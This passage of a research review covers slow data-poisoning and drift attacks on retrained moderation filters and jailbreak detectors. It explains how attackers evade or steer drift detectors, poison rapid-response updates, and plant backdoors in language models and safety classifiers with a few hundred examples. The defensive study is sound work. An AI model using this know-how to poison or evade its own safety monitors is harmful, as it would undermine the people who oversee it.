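A labelling model that hasn't changed can still stop agreeing with the intended human standard, for example because users behave differently or the policy has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Rewriting the model's instructions may not be enough to fix it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most of the safety judges it tested kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples after receiving new contextual information. They changed their verdicts more often on samples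 with rare words, presumably because they had weaker priors about those samples.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

Self-labelling extends what a detector already recognises, so it helps little against an entirely new kind of jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes updating a detector starting from a few jailbreaks that got through.

The operator first has to notice that the chatbot has given a harmful answer, which may not happen until after the user has received it. A language model then writes many variants of the jailbreak with different harmful requests. The operator trains the detector on these variants and ordinary harmless prompts, much as Sangfor does with its synthetic examples.

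Peng and colleagues tested five versions of this idea on six jailbreaking strategies and three chatbots. The most successful version fine-tuned an existing detector, Llama Guard 2. After seeing one example of each strategy, the detector reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions of the attacks, which it had not seen, by 93.6%.

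When the researchers trained the detector only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average. With 1,000 attempts to write a variant of each strategy, the average fell to about 1.3%. The detector rejected only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This may be partly because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so a real service could see more false positives.

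Rapid response avoids the worst feature of selective review because it learns from inputs that the filter wrongly accepted, but it works only if the operator finds those inputs. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases in which each failure does little harm, so that there is time to respond. It may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to exploit them. Because a few examples determine so much of the training data, the quality of that data depends heavily on how carefully the operator checks those examples.

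Anthropic has since adopted rapid response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and OpenAI has proposed similar systems, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, contaminating 1% of the training set in a single update produced false negative rates of up to 96%.

That was one update, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker spread the contamination over many rounds to make it harder to notice. Piet and colleagues followed a detector through months of retraining, but no attacker was trying to influence it. To measure the risk of slow drift directly, an experiment would need to update a language-model classifier repeatedly while an attacker adapts to each new version.

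## Telling hostile drift from ordinary change

Unlike Piet and colleagues, who could assume that nobody was trying to steer their jailbreak detector, the operator of a live filter has to judge from the traffic whether a change is innocent. Operators usually start with a drift test, a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when new data differ from old data by more than chance would explain.

### Three drift tests on one series

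Suppose a forum keeps an unchanged copy of its first filter and uses it to score, from 0 to 1, the 400 posts that the current filter accepts each week. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the weekly average has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01. The average stays at 0.200 for ten weeks, then rises by 0.004 every week. For simplicity, these averages contain no random noise, but the alarm thresholds allow for it.

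The simplest test compares two adjacent windows of w weeks each. It divides the difference between their averages by the standard error of that difference:

z = (new average − old average) / (0.01 · √(2/w)).

The alarm goes off when z exceeds 3. With one-week windows, z is 0.004/0.014, or about 0.3, in every week of the drift, so the alarm is hardly more likely than on steady data, however far the average has moved in total. Longer windows give the difference more time to build up and average out more of the noise. With four-week windows, z levels off at about 2.3, so the alarm would go off only if random noise raised z above 3. With eight-week windows, z passes 3 in the eighth week.

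A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from a fixed baseline μ:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is the week's average, μ is 0.200, and k is an allowance for noise, set at half a standard error (0.005). The alarm goes off when S exceeds five standard errors, or 0.05. In the first week of drift the average is only 0.004 above the baseline, which is less than the allowance, so S stays at zero. The next five weeks add 0.003, 0.007, 0.011, 0.015 and 0.019, which brings S to 0.055 in the sixth week. The closely related Page-Hinkley test replaces μ with the average of all the data so far. The drift raises that average too, so with the same settings the alarm goes off a week later.

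ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", needs neither a preset baseline nor a preset window length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √((2/m) · v · ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ),

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, v is the variance of the values in the window, and δ sets how readily it raises false alarms. With δ = 0.05 and one check a week, at the breaks between weeks, the alarm comes in the eleventh week. The last seven weeks then average 0.029 more than the fourteen before them, and ε is 0.028.

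| Week of drift | Average score | z, one-week windows | z, eight-week windows | CUSUM (alarm above 0.05) | ADWIN, largest difference divided by ε (alarm above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.224 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.055, first alarm | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.232 | 0.3 | 3.6, first alarm | 0.105 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.244 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.210 | 1.04, first alarm |

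ADWIN is slowest here partly because its threshold allows for the many splits it tries and doesn't assume normally distributed noise. Other settings could change the order. The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of test. If the forum reset μ to the latest weekly average at every retraining, CUSUM would add 0.004 − 0.005 each week and stay at zero. ADWIN has a milder form of this problem. After an alarm, it drops the oldest data until no split stands out, so the posts that set off the alarm become part of the new baseline.

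A test can miss some changes even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies these changes for several common choices of windows. For example, if a test compares two adjacent one-week sliding windows, any pattern that repeats exactly every week gives both windows the same average. A steady rise can be detected with enough data, and the one-week windows above missed it only because of noise.

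Hinder and colleagues also used window length to separate a leak in a water network from the usual difference between weekday and weekend demand. A test with one-day windows reacted to the weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. They recommend that defenders who don't know what to expect combine tests with different windows, because a change then goes undetected only if every test misses it.

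### Tests on labels, inputs and scores

A team can apply the same formulas to the filter's error rate, to features of the inputs, or to the filter's scores.

Many standard drift detectors monitor the error rate, according to the review in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020). The team cares about the error rate, but measuring it requires correct labels. The forum in the watch example counted the seller's accepted posts as harmless, so a test on its filter's error rate would not have raised an alarm at any point in the five weeks.

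Drift tests that use only the inputs need no labels, but they react to ordinary changes, such as exam season, as readily as to an attack. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that such false alarms waste labelling effort and reduce users' trust in the system. Their earlier method, margin density, counts how many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain, because a change there is more likely to affect accuracy.

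When a filter keeps retraining, its scores can stay the same even as the posts drift. The watch seller's posts got the same score every week from the filter in use, and only the original filter's scores showed the drift. The series above therefore scores posts with an unchanged copy of the filter. Nobody can shift that copy by posting, though it may be out of date and bad at blocking current abuse.

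### Why an alarm doesn't reveal the cause

If an attack and an innocent trend would produce the same distribution of data, any test on those data raises the alarm equally often for both. More generally, the gap between the two alarm rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. Getting past this limit requires further information, such as account histories or labels from someone who has read the posts.

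An attacker can also choose how fast to shift the data, and has plenty of room to do so because ordinary traffic may vary far more than an attack requires. The real network traffic data that Rubinstein and colleagues used was too unstable for their multi-week test even without an attack.

Telling hostile drift from ordinary change matters most where a drift alarm automatically triggers retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests a policy of retraining only when a drift detector goes off, as an alternative to retraining on a schedule or never. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but in a filter under attack, the alarm would trigger training on the suspicious data.

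### Research on adversarial drift

Work on this problem goes back at least to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). The paper covers malware detectors that retrain regularly, and adversaries who make changes either to evade the current classifier or to make later evasion easier, which is close to the aim of slow drift.

*Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi's slides on the paper, describes the paper's main proposal, which is to train a separate classifier for each malware family and combine their verdicts. A campaign that changes one family should then disturb only one classifier. The system should also be responsive, meaning that once someone confirms the label of an important sample, the system must classify that sample correctly, if necessary through a blacklist or whitelist around the model. For a moderation filter, the equivalent of per-family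 classifiers might be separate models for scams, threats and so on. This wouldn't stop an attack on the scam model, but it would narrow down where to look.

Sethi and Kantardzic list three properties that distinguish adversarial drift from other drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it is always aimed at making that classifier fail. Their defence relies on the second of these. They divide the input features into two sets that are about equally informative and train a model on each. One model makes the decisions, and the other stays hidden. An attacker who has learned by trial and error what the visible model accepts cannot learn the same about the hidden one, so the two models start to disagree. When disagreement rises, the team labels a batch of inputs to check whether accuracy has fallen, and retrains if it has.

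Researchers simulated an attack halfway through each of four data streams, including one of phishing websites. A system with a fixed division of features detected all four attacks. On the phishing data, it averaged 90.1% accuracy using labels for only about 4% of the stream, compared with 68.9% for a model that never changed and 93.8% for one that had every label. Margin density detected none of the attacks, partly because the researchers designed the simulated attacker to discard any input likely to fall in the classifier's uncertain region.

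These were evasion attacks, so they didn't poison the hidden model. If a team trained both models on the visible one's labels, the hidden model would gradually learn the same mistakes, and the two might never disagree. The hidden model would need independent labels to be useful against slow drift.

Korycki and Krawczyk state that existing drift detectors can't tell real drift from adversarial drift caused by poisoning. An attacker may inject single corrupted examples or a coherent group that looks like a new trend. The system may then adapt to a false change or adapt too slowly to a real one. Poisoned examples can also use up the labelling budget, because a team will want to label examples that look new, and it pays for those labels even if the labeller recognises the examples as fake.

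Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data, with two mechanisms that limit the influence of examples that look corrupted. They tested it on 12 data streams, switching the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. At the higher rates, classifiers that relied on five existing drift detectors were often little more accurate than guessing, while the one using the new detector showed no sharp decline on any stream.

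Random label changes are very different from a slow drift attack, though. The approach also assumes that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks come periodically and make up a small part of the data. An attack whose influence grows a little every week better fits that description of real drift.

### What malware studies have measured

The best measurements of drift come from malware, because researchers have large collections of dated programs with fairly reliable labels. But hostile drift is hard to separate from ordinary change in malware. *Trident* (2026) attributes drift in this field to attackers continually adapting to new defences, and cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. So even the everyday drift in these datasets is largely adversarial. Most of it is presumably evasion, but the datasets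 don't record which samples, if any, were meant to influence retraining.

For years, evaluations understated drift. If researchers split a collection at random, they may train a classifier on December's malware and test it on November's, so it learns from data that would not yet have existed. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) explains how this skews results and why tests must follow chronological order. Pendlebury and Cavallaro (2018), in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations*, reported that most evaluations of security classifiers had biases that inflated their results. Experiments by Kantchelian and colleagues, including a comparison of malware from before and after a mid-April date, had already led to advice against random cross-validation.

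Another line of work withholds judgment on unfamiliar samples. A method called Transcend compares a new program with the training data through p-values. The p-value for a class is the share of that class's training samples that are at least as unusual for the class as the new one. Transcend calculates

credibility = p-value for the predicted class,

confidence = 1 − the highest p-value for any other class.

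Suppose a classifier labels a program harmless, but only 3% of the harmless training programs are at least as unusual for their class as this program is, while 40% of the malware samples are at least as unusual for malware as it is. The label's credibility is 0.03 and its confidence is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Their product, 0.018, is low, so the program goes to an analyst. Transcend's successor, Transcendent, performs about as well or better with less computation. These methods help against sudden novelty, but their usefulness against slow drift depends on the reference data. If each round's accepted samples are added to that data, next month's slightly stranger sample will look familiar.

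In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner combined regular retraining with human labels. Their classifier scores its own uncertainty about each new app and sends the apps with the highest scores to an analyst, who decides whether each is malware and which family it belongs to. The classifier then trains on the enlarged data set. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes the evaluation, which moved forward one month at a time under a fixed labelling budget and counted only results from the nineteenth month on.

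Labels from an analyst are a much better defence than self-labelling, but the analyst reviews only the samples the classifier is unsure about. Malware that the classifier confidently accepts does not reach the analyst, as in the apple tasting problem.

Researchers are now moving away from relying on analysts because labelling is expensive. *CITADEL* (2025) calls sustained labelling impractical at Android's scale and tries to adapt with few labels. *ADAPT* (2025) uses pseudo-labels, a form of self-labelling, and acknowledges that defending against targeted poisoning of the unlabelled data remains an open challenge. Researchers have mostly studied drift and attacks separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which covers more than a decade of Android apps, describes their interaction as insufficiently characterised.

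### Misleading the drift detector itself

A drift detector is another model, and an attacker may try to get past it too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a malware classifier together with either Transcendent or a detector called CADE. CADE converts each program into a point and measures its distance d from the centre of each class. If the median distance for that class's training samples is d̃, the anomaly score is

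|d − d̃| / (b · d̃),

where b is a constant. A program counts as unfamiliar if its score is high for every class.

In most of the tests, an analyst inspected the 500 least familiar of about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android programs. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and couldn't choose labels. To succeed, a malicious program had to pass as harmless and stay out of the 500 that the analyst inspected.

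Attacks that worked almost every time on the classifier alone didn't always work on the classifier and CADE together. Larger changes to a program generally helped it past the classifier but could make it more anomalous by CADE's measure. More poison could also backfire, because CADE's network had to keep the poisoned samples distinguishable and couldn't fit them all near the centre of the harmless samples. Attackers therefore face a trade-off when a second detector is built differently from the classifier, at least when they act in a single round, as they did here. Yang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who moves the centre gradually over many rounds.

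*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) found that attackers can reduce the drift visible in a classifier's outputs by keeping altered malware similar to ordinary malware. But *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites research in which an existing drift detector unexpectedly caught adversarial samples. The absence of a drift alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though an alarm is still worth investigating.

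### Signals that point to an adversary

Since the statistics alone can't settle the matter, a team has to look at where a drift comes from and how it behaves.

Drift that comes from a few accounts is suspicious, particularly if the accounts are new or act together. The best evidence for this signal is the coordinated false voting on web mail that Ramachandran and colleagues uncovered. No study covered here tests the signal on gradual poisoning of a filter, and Korycki and Krawczyk argue that poison from several sources may be harder to detect. The pattern can also have an innocent explanation, such as a school class joining a forum in the same week.

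Experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues on updates to face templates directly support treating movement in one direction as a sign of attack. But even their check risked many false alarms, and a forum's traffic has more reasons to change steadily than one person's face does. Slang and products, for example, move in one direction for months.

Similar caution is needed when only the harmful class changes, the first property on Sethi and Kantardzic's list. *Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2025), a set of slides by Marcus Botacin, shows that changes in malware, not harmless software, caused the overall loss of performance in its data. One-sided drift is therefore normal in this field and isn't by itself a sign of poisoning.

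A build-up of accepted posts near the decision boundary, week after week, would be worth investigating, but a team that watches only the boundary will miss some attackers. On a centroid detector, the most effective poison lies exactly on the boundary, which is why the watch seller's posts stayed just below the threshold. The attackers in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation deliberately kept away from the boundary. They were evading a filter and had no need to move it.

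Perhaps the most telling sign would be drift that follows the filter's releases. An attacker working towards the filter's threshold has to adjust after each update, while users talking about a new phone have no reason to. Spam archives show this kind of reaction for evasion, with many tricks becoming rarer after a SpamAssassin release began to detect them. A large service could check for it by releasing a new version to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. If each group's traffic shifted only after that group's release, coincidence would be unlikely. But none of these studies tried this on a slow drift attack, and an attacker with accounts in several groups would make the result less clear.

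The value of a signal also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one drift alarm in 100 is hostile, and a signal appears in 80% of hostile cases and 10% of ordinary ones. An alarm with that signal has a 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%, probability of being hostile. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises the probability to 39%, though in practice the signals may well overlap and add less. That would be weak grounds for banning anyone, but it's a good reason to keep the posts involved out of the training data until a person has labelled them.

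## Limiting what enters training and how far one update can go

An attack may never raise an alarm, so a team can apply controls in every retraining round instead of waiting for an alarm before holding posts back. These controls limit which data enter training or how much training can change the filter. Nearly all of them also slow down learning from legitimate users.

### Caps on accounts and sources

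A cap limits how many training examples one account or source can supply. Suppose a forum collects 10,000 clean posts a week and one spammer's account adds another 1,000, which is 9.1% of the total. A cap of five posts per account leaves the spammer with only five, but it also removes some clean posts by very active users, say 2,000 of them. To get back to 9.1%, the spammer now needs 800 posts, which takes 160 accounts.

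A cap on how much training data each account can contribute protects a filter only to the extent that the service limits the creation and theft of accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users, as spammers did when they cast false votes through stolen accounts. The cap also excludes some of the filter's most useful data, because very active users may be the first to use new slang or discuss new products.

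Kloft and Laskov thought it would be exorbitantly expensive for an attacker to supply 5% to 20% of the traffic on a highly visible site. They still thought limiting the attacker's traffic was not enough on its own, because it is a passive defense, so they combined it with an alarm on false positives.

### Waiting for better labels

Some labels become more accurate with time. Suppose victims report half of all scam posts within a week and 90% within five weeks. A forum that treats unreported posts as harmless would mislabel half of the scams if it trained on them after one week, but only 10% if it waited five weeks.

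A delay also slows the attacker. If the watch seller has to see one step take effect before taking the next, a four-week delay lengthens the five-week attack to 25 weeks. That gives the team more time to notice the campaign and trace the posts behind it.

The filter also learns about new scams four weeks later. With correct labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining on the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected, so a delay may do little harm when abuse changes slowly. A team could also train on confirmed scams immediately and hold back only the posts labelled harmless. But if a new phone appears in this week's scams while the harmless posts about it are still held back, the filter may learn to block the phone's name.

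Delaying training on new data helps only if better labels arrive in the meantime. A user who gets a useful answer from a jailbreak won't report it however long the delay, so reviewers have to look for these cases themselves.

### Auditing accepted inputs

In a random audit, people label a sample of the inputs that the filter accepted, without seeing the filter's scores. If a fraction p of the accepted inputs comes from one campaign, a sample of n inputs contains at least one from that campaign with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

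| Campaign's share of accepted inputs | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Reviewers would therefore easily find an attack on a centroid detector that needs 5.5% of the data, provided they recognise what they see. Doing 3,000 reviews takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Finding a much smaller campaign this way is impractical for most teams.

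Reviewers may also correctly label poisoned examples as harmless. The watch seller began with ordinary talk about watches, which no honest reviewer would call a scam. An audit is much better at finding mislabeled harmful inputs than clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct.

An audit corrects only the labels in the sample. If reviewers check 1,000 of a week's 100,000 accepted posts and find that 2% are scams, the other 99,000 probably contain about 1,980 more. The team can then postpone the update or relabel similar posts, but it shouldn't just correct the 20 labels and train on the rest. No published experiment appears to measure how well audits, caps or delays work against slow poisoning of a moderation filter, so the case for them rests largely on arithmetic like this.

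### Testing what each item does to accuracy

Nelson and colleagues tested a more direct method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), on SpamBayes. RONI trains a small filter with and without a new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse.

To measure how each new message affected the filter, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, half of them spam, and repeated this five times. The training set was small so that adding one message would have a measurable effect. Adding a dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message in the test without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

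The test missed attack messages aimed at one email because they raise the scores of words that the 50 test messages may not contain. A slow drift attack on one kind of scam can go undetected for the same reason, unless the team already has examples of that scam to test on. Training several extra models for every item would also take a great deal of computation with a large neural filter.

### How harmless items add up

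Testing items separately can fail even with the right test examples. Suppose a filter blocks every post that scores 0.5 or more, and a team checks each new training post against 50 known scam adverts that score between 0.60 and 0.90. A seller submits 1,000 posts, each of which would lower the adverts' scores by 0.0005. Any one post alone would leave every advert well above 0.5, so the check finds no new errors and all 1,000 posts pass. Together, they lower the scores by 0.5, and the filter accepts all 50 adverts.

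Testing the posts in batches of 100 doesn't solve the problem if the team adds each batch to the original data on its own, because each batch lowers the scores by only 0.05. The team has to test all the posts admitted since the last trusted version together. In this example, the combined test would show the first advert getting through after 201 posts.

Screening items by their content has a similar weakness, because the items it misses may be enough for an attack to work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) ran four guard models over training data for AI agents that included 1,242 poisoned web examples. Two of the models flagged nothing. The most sensitive one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned examples and no harmless ones. That would still leave more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough for the attack to have some success.

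*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), developed for pairs of images and texts, instead looks for relationships across a whole data set, such as similar texts attached to very different images, or phrases that recur among examples that are unusual in other ways. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Some attacks designed with knowledge of the method got past it, and it also removed clean examples from data sets that contained no poison.

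Losing about 5% of the clean data every week might be acceptable if the losses were random, but unusual harmless examples are more likely to look suspicious, and the filter may need those examples to learn about a new trend. The tests also examined each data set as a whole, so they don't show whether the method would detect a campaign that adds a few examples in each of many rounds.

### Votes by models from different periods

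Because attacks are often short, *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed training many small models on separate slices of time and letting them vote on which data to keep. If an attack lasted only a few hours, most of the models would not have been trained on it and would flag it as abnormal.

The researchers tested the method on 500 hours of traffic to three web servers. They cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each, which gave 100 models. These models voted on the packets in the next 100 hours. The researchers trained the final detector on the packets that passed the vote and tested it on the last 100 hours.

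Without this cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attacks, because its training data contained the same attacks. With cleaning, it caught all of them on all three servers, but its false positive rate rose from at most 0.07% to at most 0.34%. Another detector, Payl, improved less. It caught 61% to 87% of the attacks after cleaning, and its false positive rate on one server rose from 0.8% to 6.6%.

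Cretu and colleagues then put one kind of attack packet into every slice and into the data they were cleaning. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that different sites share models of the traffic they have rejected, so an attacker would have to mislead all of them at once. Sharing these models could help against a campaign that other sites have recognised as abuse, but less against posts that look harmless everywhere.

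Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, later aimed to automate a detector's daily maintenance. Older small models clean the newest one's training data by voting on what to keep. Kloft and Laskov objected that an attacker who knows the small models can write inputs that all of them accept. Slow drift attackers already write inputs that current models accept, and here the vote would let those inputs through for the next model to learn from.

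An attack takes longer when each slice covers more time. In the test with poison in every slice, the system discarded a packet if votes to label it abnormal were more than 35% of the total. If the 100 models had equal votes, an attacker would need at least 65 of them to accept the packet. With three-hour slices, that would take 195 hours of contaminated traffic, or about eight days. With one model per week, it would take 65 weeks.

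### Guarantees measured in months

Wang and Feizi turned this idea into a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular decision. Most such proofs limit the number of poisoned examples, but theirs allows any number and limits the attack's timing instead. They measure an attack's "earliness", or how long before the end of data collection it began, and its "duration", or how long it lasted.

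Temporal aggregation trains one new classifier per period on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k classifiers vote on each input. Suppose a forum keeps 24 monthly classifiers, each trained on one month of posts, and 20 of them vote to block an advert. An attack that began within the last seven months can have affected at most seven of the classifiers. Even if all seven switched from "block" to "accept", the forum would still block the advert by 13 votes to 11. An eighth switched vote would produce a tie.

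Training each classifier on more months of data weakens the guarantee. If each classifier trains on n months, an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + n − 1 classifiers. With a year of data per classifier, a one-month attack can affect 12 of the 24.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a classifier had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 single-month classifiers, a sizeable share of the test headlines had guarantees against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was slightly lower than that of the best single classifier, which got 54% of the headlines right. They calculated these guarantees on clean data and didn't run an attack.

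The effect of including older data depended on the subject. Extending the training data from the latest month to the latest twelve months lowered a classifier's accuracy on world news headlines from 59% to 26%, but raised it on travel headlines from 52% to 62%.

The drawback could be much greater for a safety filter. If a new kind of scam appears and all 24 classifiers vote to accept it, the forum has to train 13 new ones before the majority changes. It could block the scam sooner with a separate rule, but voting slows legitimate changes as much as hostile ones. An attacker who keeps up the attack for 13 months can also change the majority.

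The proof assumes that attackers can't set the dates on their data, which is reasonable if the service records when each post arrived. Self-labelling causes a subtler problem, because if last year's filter labelled this year's posts, an attack that ended long ago can still put wrong labels into new data. The labels need to come from a source that the earlier poison couldn't influence.

### Keeping trusted data in every round

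A team can also limit the effect of the new data it accepts, for example by including the same trusted examples in every update. On a centroid detector, the average displacement, measured in radii, can't exceed the ratio of attack points to clean points. If trusted data filled half of every training set, the limit for an attacker who supplies 20% of the new data would fall from 0.25 to 0.11 radii. But if the forum's ordinary traffic moved by one radius, the detector would move only half a radius.

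Robust statistics such as those in ANTIDOTE reduce the influence of extreme values, whereas trusted data also counteract small steps that look normal. The trusted set needs both abuse and harmless examples that resemble it. Without the harmless examples, repeating the set in every round may teach the filter to block too much.

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, studied language models that an attacker had altered before release. The models behaved safely until a user trained them on harmless data, such as maths problems, and then became harmful. Adding 50 harmful requests and the model's original refusals to that training reduced harmful answers on a standard test from 61.5% to zero, but it also made the model refuse 44% of the harmless requests in another test.

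### Penalising movement away from a fixed reference

Lee and colleagues' own method uses the same 50 requests as a reference. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless version, for example replacing a request to install software from an untrusted link with one to open the official download page. Before each training step, the method estimates what the step would do. It adds a penalty if the original refusal would become less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless one. In simplified form, the training objective is

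task loss + μ · average[max(0, loss of refusal on harmful requests) + max(0, gain of refusal on harmless requests)],

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes in the safe direction cost nothing. The method measures every change from the released model and never from the previous training step, so a series of small changes like the one in the watch example would count in full.

The researchers also trained one of the poisoned models on three tasks in succession:

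| After training on | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, penalty | Harmless requests refused, penalty | Harmless requests refused, examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 61.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 44.0% |
| Medical questions | 64.5% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 25.2% |
| Programming | 73.0% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 23.2% |

Renewing the reference before each task gave 4.5% harmful answers after the third task, compared with 1.5% for the original reference. The difference is too small to show which is better, but there is a clear reason to keep the original when a filter is under slow attack, because each renewal would add to the reference whatever change the attacker had already achieved.

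The experiment is encouraging but only partly relevant to slow drift. The attacker had poisoned the model in advance, all the later training data were clean, and nobody chose new examples after each round to get around the penalty. For a moderation filter, the reference could be a list of known scams and harmless posts that resemble them, with the scores that a trusted version of the filter gave them. The list protects only against changes that affect its examples or similar inputs. Staff also have to update it when the rules change, or the penalty will work against the new policy.

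### Why a small share can be enough

Keeping the attacker's share of the training data low may not be enough to protect a model, although the formulas for centroid detectors suggest that it can be. The doubt comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

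The same pattern appeared when existing models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to train a model to misuse software tools when it saw a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. These results suggest that a defender should limit the number of suspicious examples as well as their share.

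In a retraining loop, a limit on how much data one source can contribute needs to apply across rounds. If a team adds 100,000 new examples a week and limits each source to 0.1% of them, one source can supply 100 examples a week. If old data stays in the training set, that source can have 300 examples in it after three weeks and 5,200 after a year.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can even help an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data sets that had little effect alone but produced a backdoor when combined with similar clean examples.

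In one experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network learned to classify patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but did the same with only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

They then added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4. The poison now made up only 5% of the images of these digits, but the network classified 60.5% of the patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. It made this mistake on at most 0.3% of images without the patch. Adding 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the 9.8% figure to 6.2%, so the effect of adding clean data depended on which digits it contained.

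Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned images, the shape of the digit and the patch always occur together, so the network can attribute the wrong label to either. Clean images with the same shapes and correct labels rule out the shape as the explanation and leave the patch. In the regression model, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

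Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists putting weight on the ordinary features and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 10,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.69, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

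This is a problem for any defence that tests suspicious data separately. A team might train a trial model on one source's examples, find nothing wrong, and then add them to a large clean data set where they do harm. The trial has to include the other data that the real update will use. The effect does need a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in one language-model experiment, diluting a very small number of them far enough weakened the backdoor again.

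### What carries over to classifiers

The finding about counts seems to apply to safety classifiers. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that the same small number of poisoned examples could install a backdoor in a type of filter developed at Anthropic, regardless of the size of the training set. The attack by Huang and colleagues on a jailbreak detector likewise needed only 1% of the training data. The evidence that clean data can strengthen poison in a classifier is weaker, since it comes from one small digit-recognition network.

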